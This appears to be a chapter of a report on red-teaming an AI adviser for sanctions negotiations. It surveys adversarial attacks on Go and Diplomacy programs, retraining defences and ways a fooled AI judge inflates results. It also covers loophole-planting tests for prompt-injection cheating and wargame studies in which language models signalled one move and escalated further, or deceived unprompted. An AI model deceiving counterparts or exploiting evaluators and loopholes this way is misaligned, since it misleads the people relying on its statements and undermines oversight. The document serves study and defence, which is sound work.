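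The attacker started from a random network. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues first set it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched more deeply.

Wang and colleagues' first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. They then barred KataGo from passing early and ran the attack again. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring.

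This second attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attack used about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

Human amateurs could beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo because it had found a weakness in KataGo's play. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Testers should try to reproduce exploits by hand in this way, because success shows that people can understand and carry them out.

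KataGo had been widely used since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. An adviser could similarly give good advice for years without meeting a state that has found its weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attacker also had far more practice than a state would get without a copy of the adviser.

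In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked newer versions of KataGo, including some trained against the known attacks, and again found ways to beat them.

### What more effort and knowledge buy the attacker

Diplomacy without messages shows more clearly how the measured loss depends on the attacker. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents that easily beat the previous best programs. They tested each agent by putting one attacker in a game with six copies of it. An attacker no better than the agent would win 14.3% of games on average. In the main text, the researchers report win rates as high as 48% for the strongest attackers, and some of the margins in the appendix imply higher rates.

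Each turn, the attacker sampled a few sets of orders that the six copies might give. It then chose the orders of its own that did best on average against those samples. Anthony and colleagues varied the number of samples and how much the attacker could borrow from its target. These are the results against FPPI-2, the strongest of the three agents they studied most closely, in percentage points above break-even:

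| What the attacker used | 1 sample | 2 samples | 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like candidate orders, and another agent's evaluation of positions | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| The target's own candidate orders and evaluations, plus the human-like orders | 22 | 34 | 41 |

Both kinds of attacker were still improving at four samples, so the true exploitability is probably higher than 41 points. Testers who ran only the least resource-intensive attack would have reported 2 points.

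The weaker kind of attack also gave a misleading trend. It became less effective against the agents as training went on, but the strongest attack that Anthony and colleagues found did about as well at the end of training as it had earlier. Of the three agents, FPPI-2 was the hardest for other programs to play against, yet it lost to its best attack by the largest margin, though only slightly larger than the next.

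Human experts may miss exploits too. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports that the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention averaged 22.5% over 35 games when they tried to exploit an agent that imitated human play. A trained attacker scored at least 54% against the same agent. A government that relied on a few experienced diplomats to look for weaknesses in its adviser might find only the smaller ones.

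The same researchers had a stronger agent, SearchBot, but it took at least a minute per turn, which was too slow for training an attacker. They trained a fast imitation of it and attacked that instead, scoring at least 42%. They believe SearchBot itself is much less exploitable, and the two experts averaged only 5.7% against it. Testers who train B on a faster imitation of the adviser may likewise find weaknesses that the adviser lacks and miss weaknesses that only the adviser has.

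These Diplomacy agents are old and newer ones play much better, but the reason for plotting loss against effort still applies. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They differ in how hard an attacker has to work. If A's loss reaches 4 after a few hundred simulated games, the adviser is unsafe against almost anyone. If it stays near zero until the attacker has played millions, A has to judge whether B could get a copy of the adviser and search that long.

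However, a curve can flatten because the attacker has reached its own limit, even when the target is still exploitable. This happened to one of Tseng and colleagues' attackers, which stopped improving after about 1,400 days of GPU time, when it was winning only 4% of games against a version of KataGo that used 4,096 steps of search per move. A different attacker won 42% of games against the same version, even with KataGo's search increased to 65,536 steps per move.

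### Attacks on language models

An adviser is more likely to be a language model than a board-game program, and newer research has found similar weaknesses in language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a game called Trust-and-Split. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the large one, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. A similar pattern appeared against GPT-5 nano. Both targets ran with little reasoning, so the result may not hold for a model that reasons for longer.

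The same attack failed against models trained with Advantage Alignment, which play a version of tit-for-tat. The attacker learned to cooperate with them because cooperating earned it the highest reward. A's testers would like their simulated B to learn similarly that keeping the agreement earns more than faking, but testing with one kind of attacker is not enough to establish this.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested how predictable six models are, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each played a one-round game in which Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns $80 for Top and Left, $20 for Bottom and Right, and $10 otherwise. Column earns $20 when Row gets $10 and $10 when Row gets more. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, because Column could exploit a more predictable choice. With reasoning on, the models chose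 Top as Row 95% to 99.7% of the time. Foster also scaled the prizes up, which made little difference.

A Column who knows this plays Right. Row then earns little more than $10, instead of the $18.75 it would average in equilibrium. People do no better, since 96% of the human subjects in an earlier experiment also chose Top.

Foster also found that when the $80 prize was only $20, the models playing Row nearly always chose whichever option the prompt listed first. The three commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Because Foster had switched the order in half of the prompts, the models still chose each option about half the time overall, which looks like perfect mixing. An adviser might similarly give too much weight to whatever comes first in its file on B. Its average over shuffled files would not show this bias, but B could exploit it by timing its withdrawal so that the good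 news always came first. The testers should therefore break their results down by the order and wording of the evidence.

Foster also warns that people who delegate decisions to the same model may share its weaknesses, so an opponent can learn to exploit one person and then use the same method on another. If A builds its adviser on a commercial model, B can practise its attacks on that model without stealing anything.

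### How many attackers are enough?

If each attacker independently has a 20% chance of finding the undeclared site, the chance that all of them miss it is 33% with five attackers (0.8⁵) and 4% with fourteen (0.8¹⁴). But if the simulator allows equipment only in barracks and declared depots, no attacker can find the site, however many are run.

The testers will not know the 0.2 in advance. If 60 attackers find nothing, a calculation known as the rule of three tells the testers how high the discovery rate could still be. If each attacker finds an exploit with probability *p*, all 60 fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

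(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049.

If the discovery rate were above about 5%, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. For larger numbers of runs, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 clean runs.

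The bound applies to attackers of the same kind, with the same budget, in the same simulator. It may not hold for others, as KataGo's history shows. After KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the ring attack, Wang and colleagues' old attacker won 0 of 50 games against a new version. By the rule of three, that attacker's true win rate was below about 6%. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo now used 4,096 steps of search per move instead of 32.

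Real states may find exploits more often than the testers' simulated attackers do. Their planners may work on the problem for months, know places that the simulator leaves out, or hear from an ally what fooled A last time. Even if states were no better than the simulated attackers, a discovery rate of 5% would mean a 64% chance that at least one of twenty rivals, working independently, finds an exploit. The discovery rate also doesn't measure damage. An exploit that only one attacker in a hundred finds can still reduce A's payoff by 8 every time an insincere state uses it.

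### False findings

Some exploits that attackers report are faults in the simulator, such as a battalion being photographed in two towns on the same day. Timbers and colleagues' attacker learned to beat a strong Go program regardless of how much search it used, but the wins depended on the way computers score the game. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given the win to the program.

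When the testers find such a fault, they should fix it and run the attacks again, because an attacker that has found an easy trick may stop searching before it finds a more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after they had blocked the passing trick.

Testers can also check how readily their attackers exploit the simulator instead of the adviser. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in games between two language models. One is a file that reveals the opponent's instructions, and another lets a player add text to the opponent's prompt. Because the researchers know where the loopholes are, they can check whether a model used them. A's testers could plant similar loopholes, but they would have to decide what counts as cheating. Reading the adviser's instructions breaks the rules if B is supposed to know nothing, but is fair if the test assumes that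 the rule has leaked.

A more dangerous error is to let a model that the attacker can fool decide the true outcome. In most of the games that KataGo lost to the ring attack, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Wang and colleagues could still score those games correctly because the rules of Go determine the winner. If they had stopped each game early and used KataGo's estimate as the result, they would have recorded most of these losses as wins.

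The same mistake would be easy to make with an adviser. Suppose a language model reads a summary of each run and judges whether B kept the agreement. It sees roughly what the adviser saw, and it detects the undeclared site only 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, it records a payoff of +4 as if B had been honest. The recorded average is then

½ × 4 + ½ × (0.4 × (−8) + 0.6 × 4) = 1.6.

The testers would report a loss of 0.4 when the real loss is 4. To avoid this, they should compute the outcome from the simulator's record of where the equipment is and whether B goes back into the province. A judge still has to decide some questions, such as whether a large police force breaks the spirit of the agreement. The judge should have the full record, including everything B hid from the adviser, and people should check a sample of its answers.

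Correlated attackers also create false confidence, because the rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Sixty attackers built on the same language model with similar prompts may all overlook the same thing. If the 60 come from five families of 12, and the members of each family always succeed or fail together, the testers have only five independent results. Even if all five are clean, the discovery rate could still be as high as 45%.

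Tseng and colleagues ran into this problem in Go. Most of their effective attackers used a version of the ring attack, and many had started from an earlier attacker that already used it. To encourage variety, they started some attackers from much earlier in training, before the ring attack had appeared. One of these discovered a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of its games at a moderate level of search. Another began from the same point but still ended up with the ring attack, so starting earlier does not guarantee a new exploit.

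The researchers also saw that a weak attacker can make its target look more robust than it is. Three of the KataGo versions they trained seemed fairly robust against the attackers trained to beat them, but a later attacker beat all three. The researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

Testers can also get variety by using different search methods. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which needs no training and looks for situations where an agent plays badly. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example of each of many kinds instead of just the best overall. In the sanctions case, the testers could keep the most damaging plan that uses timing, the most damaging one that uses a friendly militia, and so on. They could also group the confirmed exploits by the mistake the adviser makes in each. Twenty plans that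 all hide equipment outside the monitored area would then count as one weakness, and the testers could see which other parts of the adviser's reasoning no one has yet managed to attack.

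## Retraining the adviser against the exploits found

Once the testers have confirmed an exploit, they can repair the adviser by changing the evidence it demands, changing how much that evidence counts or earns, or training the adviser against the attackers that fooled it. Each repair can stop the undeclared-site exploit from working but can also leave A worse off than the testers expect.

### Changing the evidence

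B can pass all of A's checks for 7 because inspectors visit only the depots on B's list. Suppose A adds surprise inspections of undeclared sites, and inspectors find the hidden equipment with probability *p*. A state they catch gets no relief and pays a penalty of 5, perhaps by forfeiting a deposit. B spends 7 on the site either way, so cheating earns it

10(1 − *p*) − 7 − 5*p* = 3 − 15*p*.

B no longer gains by cheating when *p* is above 0.2. To catch B, inspectors have to choose the right site and recognise what they find there. If they can visit a quarter of the plausible sites and overlook three in ten of the hidden stores at those they visit, *p* is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, so B still cheats.

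A's payoff jumps at that point. With *p* at 0.15, cheating still earns B 0.75, so every insincere B cheats. A then expects ½ × 4 − ½ × 0.85 × 8 = −1.4, not much better than the −2 it gets without inspections. With *p* just above 0.2, insincere states no longer cheat and A gets the full 2. A should therefore aim well above the minimum, especially because the minimum depends on estimates. If relief is worth 13 to B instead of 10, inspectors have to catch a third of cheats. A penalty of 20 would lower the original minimum to 0.1, if A can collect it.

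A lower rate is enough if B wants the province only a little. If holding it is worth 3 to B, cheating brings 6 − 15*p* in total and honest compliance brings 5, so B complies once *p* exceeds about 0.07. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest B with probability *f*, its profit falls from 5 to 5 − 15*f*, and it will refuse the agreement if *f* is above one third.

A can also demand too much. If it requires B to demolish its barracks in the district next to the province, a sincere B's payoff falls by another 6. The pledge, withdrawal and depot inspections already reduce it by 5, so the total loss of 11 exceeds the gain of 10 from sanctions relief. The sincere state rejects the deal, A never lifts sanctions, and A's expected payoff falls to 0. Self-interested attackers would find nothing to exploit in this adviser, so testers who counted only exploits would give it a perfect score.

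### Changing the weights or thresholds

If A cannot inspect undeclared sites, it can offer less relief for the evidence it has. Relief worth 6 to B covers a sincere state's costs of 5 but not the undeclared site's cost of 7. If A's gain shrinks in proportion, its expected payoff is ½ × 2.4 = 1.2. A can also combine a smaller cut in relief with a few inspections. The table assumes that surprise inspections cost an honest B nothing extra and that demolishing the barracks costs an insincere B at least 6.

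| Repair | Sincere B's profit | Insincere B's profit from cheating | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Inspections that catch 25% of cheats | 5 | −0.75 | 2 |
| Relief worth 6 | 1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Relief worth 8, and inspections that catch 10% | 3 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| Demolition of the barracks | −1 | −3 or less | 0 |

Requiring B to withdraw more battalions would not make the undeclared site less attractive. Frankel and Kartik recommend giving less weight to easily manipulated evidence, which helps most when states' exaggeration is a matter of degree.

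Analysts can work out the effect of these repairs on paper and apply them as fixed rules outside the adviser even if it is a language model. But they have to know about the exploit first, whereas training may also protect the adviser against variants that nobody has written down.

### Training the adviser and the counterparty in turn

The testers already have a simulator and attackers, so they can alternate:

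1. Freeze the attackers and train the adviser against them, together with sincere counterparties. The reward is A's true payoff.
2. Stop when A's payoff no longer improves.
3. Freeze the adviser and train a new attacker until it succeeds or the computing budget runs out.
4. Add the new attacker to the collection and repeat.

Training against only the latest attacker can leave the adviser and attacker repeating the same strategies. In the earlier search example, an adviser that learns to search the south may forget to search the north, so B moves its equipment back there. A's payoff alternates between 2 and −2, and testers who stopped just after the adviser's turn would report 2. Keeping old attackers in the collection prevents the adviser from forgetting how to counter them. When Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker, each new KataGo could still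 beat all the earlier attackers, as long as it searched at least 16 steps per move. The researchers attribute this to a store of training games large enough to include every previous round.

Training on too many insincere states can make the adviser overly suspicious. Suppose that, after a repair, every sincere B produces the evidence and one insincere B in five can still fake it. If half of all states are sincere, the evidence raises the probability of sincerity to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 83%. This is above the two thirds A needs, and lifting sanctions gives A an expected payoff of 1.2. But if the testers train the adviser on a population that is 80% insincere, the same evidence raises the probability to only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.16) = 56%, so the adviser learns to refuse everyone and A gets 0.

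The simplest safeguard is to keep the training population close to the one A expects to meet. If the adviser needs extra practice against rare cheats, the testers can include more of them and give each less weight in the reward. Tseng and colleagues used attackers in only 18% of KataGo's training games and ordinary self-play in the rest, to preserve its general skill. Even so, the final retrained version lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both searched 4,096 steps per move. An adviser could also become harder to fool but worse at ordinary cases, so the testers should measure both.

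### Taxpayers that learned to game a tax schedule

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) trained a tax planner and the workers it taxed in the same simulation. Four or ten workers gathered and traded wood and stone, and built houses for money. They differed in how much they earned from building. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner set the tax rate for each income bracket, and the workers shared the revenue equally. Each worker learned to maximise the benefit of its after-tax income minus the burden of its labour. The planner learned to maximise social welfare.

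Training both sides at once is unstable, because each change in taxes alters what the workers should do, and each change in the workers' behaviour alters what the taxes should be. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in labour costs and taxes so that early mistakes would not discourage the workers from exploring. Tax rates were highly random at first, which taught the workers to respond to many different schedules before the planner began to optimise. A's testers could similarly train the simulated B against advisers with randomly chosen rules before they train the real adviser.

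In a simpler economy where each worker made a single decision, the planner set nearly the same taxes as the Saez formula, a standard result in optimal tax theory. In the richer economy with four workers, it beat that formula by more than 8% on a welfare measure that favoured people with low incomes, and by more than 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

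High earners learned to game the taxes by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. Zheng and colleagues did not see this under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, probably because its rates rise with income, whereas the learned schedule's rates sometimes fell as income rose. For example, suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, but one who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 60. When rates rise with income, bunching income into one year never reduces the total tax.

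The planner raised welfare despite this gaming. An adviser does not have to stop every fake either, and its developers should judge it by A's payoff after other states respond to it. If inspections to catch the last few cheats would drive away many sincere states, A may do better to accept some cheating.

The experiment also shows how data from past behaviour can mislead. The Saez formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. A standard regression on the simulated workers' incomes and taxes put it at about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare when the researchers set it to about 3. Much of the gap arose because the workers affected one another. For instance, when higher taxes led the best builder to buy fewer materials, the gatherers who sold them earned less. Similarly, records of how each state reacted to A on its own would miss a B that hires an ally's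 warehouses.

Zheng and colleagues say that their results are not ready for use in real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the assumption that people can respond only with the actions in the model. The simulated workers could move income between years, but they could not hide it or emigrate. An adviser trained against a B that cannot use undeclared sites would likewise have no training against that tactic.

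### Three attempts to make Go programs robust

Go is a good guide to what training against attackers can achieve. After Wang and colleagues discovered the ring attack, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of that attack. Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting versions and two other defences: nine rounds of alternating training and a different kind of neural network.

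The original attacker no longer seriously threatened any of them, so Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers. The last column compares the computing used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the computing used to train its target.

| Defence | KataGo-style program's search per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
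| Practice on attack positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 steps | 65% | 13% |
| Practice on attack positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 steps | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 4,096 steps | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 steps | 81% | 5% |
| Different neural network | 65,536 steps | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 version had trained on positions from the attacker that beat its predecessor, but a newly trained attacker still beat it. The program with the different network had received relatively little training, which is why its attacker's share is so large. When searching 512 steps per move, that program also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had not been trained against it. Replacing the language model inside a government's adviser could therefore leave the old weakness in place.

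All the new attackers in the table used some version of the ring. They varied its size, its location and the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human player. An amateur can defend against several of these attackers by capturing the stones inside the ring first, and against the separately trained one by not filling the last empty point next to their own stones. KataGo learned to handle the examples it practised on but did not learn these simple defences. An adviser might likewise learn to distrust a warehouse east of the province and still accept one to the west. Testers can check for this by moving the undeclared site, changing its owner and rewording its description while keeping the deception the same.

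The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 steps of search became almost useless at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, and they suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A government that plans to alternate should expect to spend most of its budget on B.

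### Negotiators that withstand hostile sellers

Training against an opponent that never learns can produce impressive results. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to buy products from another copy of the same model. The buyer had a secret budget, the seller had a secret cost, and they had six rounds to agree on a price. The buyer earned a reward of 1 for paying only the seller's cost, 0 for paying its whole budget or making no deal, and −1 for offering more than its budget.

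The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Between the 12th and 20th training updates, it pushed so hard that sellers kept walking away, much as a sincere B walks away from an adviser that demands too much. It then made more reasonable offers. Later it became aggressive again but still closed about 90% of possible deals, which the researchers attribute to better persuasion.

They tested the finished buyer on 128 new products, against the ordinary seller, three hostile personas and a seller played by GPT-5.4. Each persona was a short paragraph in the seller's instructions that told the seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. The table gives average rewards and includes GPT-5.4 as a buyer for comparison.

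| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The buyer's skill carried over to sellers it had not encountered. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, it closed fewer deals than the GPT-5.4 buyer (75% compared with 91%) but got much better prices.

However, none of these sellers learned from the buyer's behaviour or was rewarded for finding its weaknesses. The personas changed how the seller spoke and how stubborn it was, but a begging seller begged the same way whether or not it worked. In one negotiation over a cologne, the trained buyer opened at $10, rose to $25 and then $30, and claimed that it could go no higher, although its budget was $56. The seller, whose cost was about $23, accepted. A seller that had played this buyer a thousand times might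 learn that the claim is usually a bluff and hold out for more.

Just telling the seller to be stubborn cut the buyer's reward from 0.77 to 0.12, which suggests how much an adaptive seller could gain. Some of that loss may come from failed deals, which earn the seller nothing either. A seller trained by reinforcement learning would try to be as stubborn as it could without losing the sale. To measure the buyer's robustness, the researchers would need to freeze the buyer and train such a seller against it. An adviser that has passed tests against a dozen scripted versions of B would likewise need to be frozen while a new B is trained against it.

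### When the adviser keeps learning

Tseng and colleagues suggest another defence, which is to keep updating a system while attackers try to exploit it. This could shorten how long an exploit works, but it also lets B influence what the adviser learns if B is patient.

Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, studied this problem with a simple learning method. The learner keeps an estimate *q* of what each action is worth. Whenever it takes an action and receives a payoff *u*, it updates that action's estimate by

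*q* ← *q* + *α*(*u* − *q*),

where *α* sets how fast it learns. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. An opponent who knows this rule and the payoffs, and sees every move, can calculate the learner's estimates exactly. It can then plan several moves ahead, accepting a worse payoff now to push the estimates where it wants them.

In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, two learners ended up cooperating 95% of the time. When a strategic player replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, and the strategic player's payoff rose from 0.104 to 0.205 because it had steered the learner into cooperating while betraying it. In another game, where all the players wanted the same thing, a strategic player raised everyone's average payoff from 0.159 to 0.240. Steering a learner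 is therefore harmful only when interests conflict, as A's and an insincere B's do.

Suppose A's adviser keeps a trust score for B that starts at 0.5. After each agreement, the score moves a fifth of the way towards 1 if B kept its word and towards 0 if it did not. The adviser recommends sanctions relief when the score is above two thirds and B supplies the usual evidence. B honours two small agreements to exchange prisoners, which raises its score to 0.6 and then 0.68. It then uses the undeclared site. When A discovers the breach, the score falls to 0.54, but two more exchanges raise it to 0.71 and B can cheat again. If B loses 1 on each exchange, it still gains 1 overall from every cycle, while A loses 8. If A never discovers the breach, the score rises and B does not need any more exchanges.

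A could weight agreements by what is at stake. If a prisoner exchange moved the score by only a fiftieth of the remaining distance to 1, B would need 21 exchanges to get from 0.5 to above two thirds, and would lose far more on them than the 3 it gains from the site. An attacker that plans over only one agreement would never find this exploit, so the testers should let B play long sequences and add up A's payoff over all of them.

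The speed of learning also matters. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) analyses a decision-maker and a group of people who both adapt over time. In game theory, a leader chooses first and a follower responds. The paper shows that the side that updates faster ends up following, because the slower side can choose its behaviour knowing that the faster side will have adjusted before the slower side's next choice.

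They give the example of ride-hailing drivers who log off together so that the company's pricing software detects a shortage and raises fares, then log back on to earn the higher fares. If A retrains its adviser every month and B reviews its strategy once a year, B is in the drivers' position. It could make honest withdrawals until the adviser has learned to rely on them, and then start faking. If A instead fixes its rule for three years, B has to respond to A's choice. The same reasoning supports committing to a lower weight instead of continually refitting it.

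Zrnic and colleagues prove that, in one common type of prediction problem, both sides prefer the outcome when the people being predicted lead and the decision-maker follows. They assume that people can change how they appear but not the quality being predicted. Their results also require one side to update much faster than the other. The testers should therefore run the adviser at several update speeds, including with no updates at all, and compare A's payoffs.

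B may use a learning system and give it false goals. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, consider two firms whose software decides how much to produce. If both firms report their true costs to their software, each earns 1/36. If only one reports a lower cost, its software produces more, the other firm's software learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. If both do this, they produce too much and each earns only 1/50. B could likewise tell its negotiating system that the province is worth twice its real value, so that A's adviser learns to offer better terms. If A copied the trick, it might end up worse off than if neither side had used it. The attackers should therefore be free to choose the goals they give B's negotiating software, while the testers score the results with B's real goals.

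### Retesting with new attackers

After any repair, the testers should freeze the adviser and attack it with opponents that played no part in its training. Tseng and colleagues did this after their nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, so a test against those attackers alone would have suggested that the repair had worked. But the separately trained attacker, which had no access to the KataGo versions between the original and the last, won 81% of games at 512 steps of search.

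A's testers can have a second team, which has seen neither the exploits nor the training attackers, build new attackers. These should be as varied as the old ones, have at least as much computing power, and include some that plan over several of the adviser's updates. They should target the real adviser, with its inspection rules and any limits on relief in place. The testers should also run sincere states alongside the attackers and compare A's true payoff with the 0 it would get by refusing everyone.

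If the new attackers succeed, the developers will want to train the adviser on the exploits those attackers found. Those attackers are then part of the training set, so the next retest needs others that the adviser has never faced.

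## Whether language models playing states behave like states

The new attackers will probably include language models playing State B. A's ministers will ask whether a real government would have tried any attack that fools the adviser or, if none does, whether it would have kept trying for longer. Most of the evidence on whether models behave like states comes from wargames, in which players act as states in a crisis and decide turn by turn what to do.

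### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran invented nations. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people approve of. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which 12 later models sometimes deceived without being instructed to, and better reasoning did not prevent it.

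In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added a human comparison by running a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 107 national security experts and, separately, with language models simulating the teams. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. All the models in these early studies are now obsolete, so the studies matter mainly for the questions they raised.

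### Nuclear crises between three models

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a tournament with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have newer versions. His is still the most useful of these studies for building a deceptive opponent, because he recorded each model's stated intentions separately from its actions.

The models led two invented nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the one holding more territory won.

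On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then produced a signal and an action. The signal announced what the model would do, but the action didn't have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave every option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models never saw these values. A full-scale conventional assault had a value of 80, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a threat to destroy major cities 850.

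Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, meaning that at least one side reached 450 or higher on the escalation scale. This may be slightly too high, because two of the options above 450 are threats. In 76% of the games, a side reached 850. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with one up to three steps higher. The opponent saw the more extreme move but was not told it was an accident.

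Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Nuclear use also rarely made an opponent back down. Payne gives two figures for how often the opponent de-escalated after a move of 450 or more, 14% in one passage and 18% in another.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Payne counts a signal as honest if the action that followed was within 50 points of it. By that measure, Claude's and GPT-5.2's signals were honest about three quarters of the time, and Gemini's were honest half the time.

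| Model | Action matched the signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's action matched its signal 84% of the time when the action was below 200, but went further than the signal in 70% of cases between 200 and 500 and in 60% of cases above 500. Claude's written reasoning suggests that at least some of this extra escalation was deliberate. In Payne (2026), *Shall we play a game?*, an essay about the results, Claude explains one sudden nuclear escalation by saying that the other side probably expects restraint and that the move "exploits that miscalculation".

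The opponents did not adapt, although they could see Claude's last five signals and actions and a longer-lasting record of its worst betrayals. They rated Claude's signals highly credible 51% of the time, almost as often as they did GPT-5.2's (52%). GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept exceeding its stated intentions, but attributed this to poor self-control. An adviser could make the same mistake about B by blaming its record-keeping after noticing that the troop numbers do not add up.

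Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed its play most when the rules changed. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and its average action was 78. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its average action rose to 200. In one game against Gemini, it announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, while Gemini predicted another conventional attack. Payne treats this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2 chose exactly what it had announced, so if Gemini misjudged the danger because of the earlier bluffs, it was discounting a true announcement. An accident then turned the strikes into all-out war.

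An offer of relief for troops that leave within ninety days puts B under time pressure. A model that behaved well in open-ended talks may behave quite differently as the ninetieth day approaches, so A's testers should run B both with and without a deadline.

The measure of honesty has some weaknesses. The conventional options are close together on Payne's scale, and the nuclear ones are far apart. A state that announces military exercises (40) and launches a full-scale assault (80) counts as honest, but one that announces a tactical nuclear strike (450) and hits a base in the enemy's homeland (575) does not. If Payne used the same 50-point rule for Claude's results at each level, part of the contrast between its low-level honesty and its high-level deception comes from the scale. Sorting turns by the action taken also exaggerates the contrast, since turns on which Claude went further than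 announced are more likely to fall in a high group. Payne also lists the accidental 1,000 on turn 19 as GPT-5.2's action, so some of the other gaps between announcements and actions may also be accidents.

A bigger difficulty in applying the results to an adviser is that players in Payne's games could not hide their actions. Both sides always learned what the other had done, whereas an insincere B needs A to go on believing that the tanks have left. False signals may also have been able to mislead only about later moves. According to Payne's detailed description of a turn, neither side saw the other's signal until the next turn, when it appeared beside the action, though another passage suggests that an opponent could weigh the signal before moving. His results show that models will say one thing and do another without instructions to deceive, but not whether a model would stage a withdrawal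 or could do it well.

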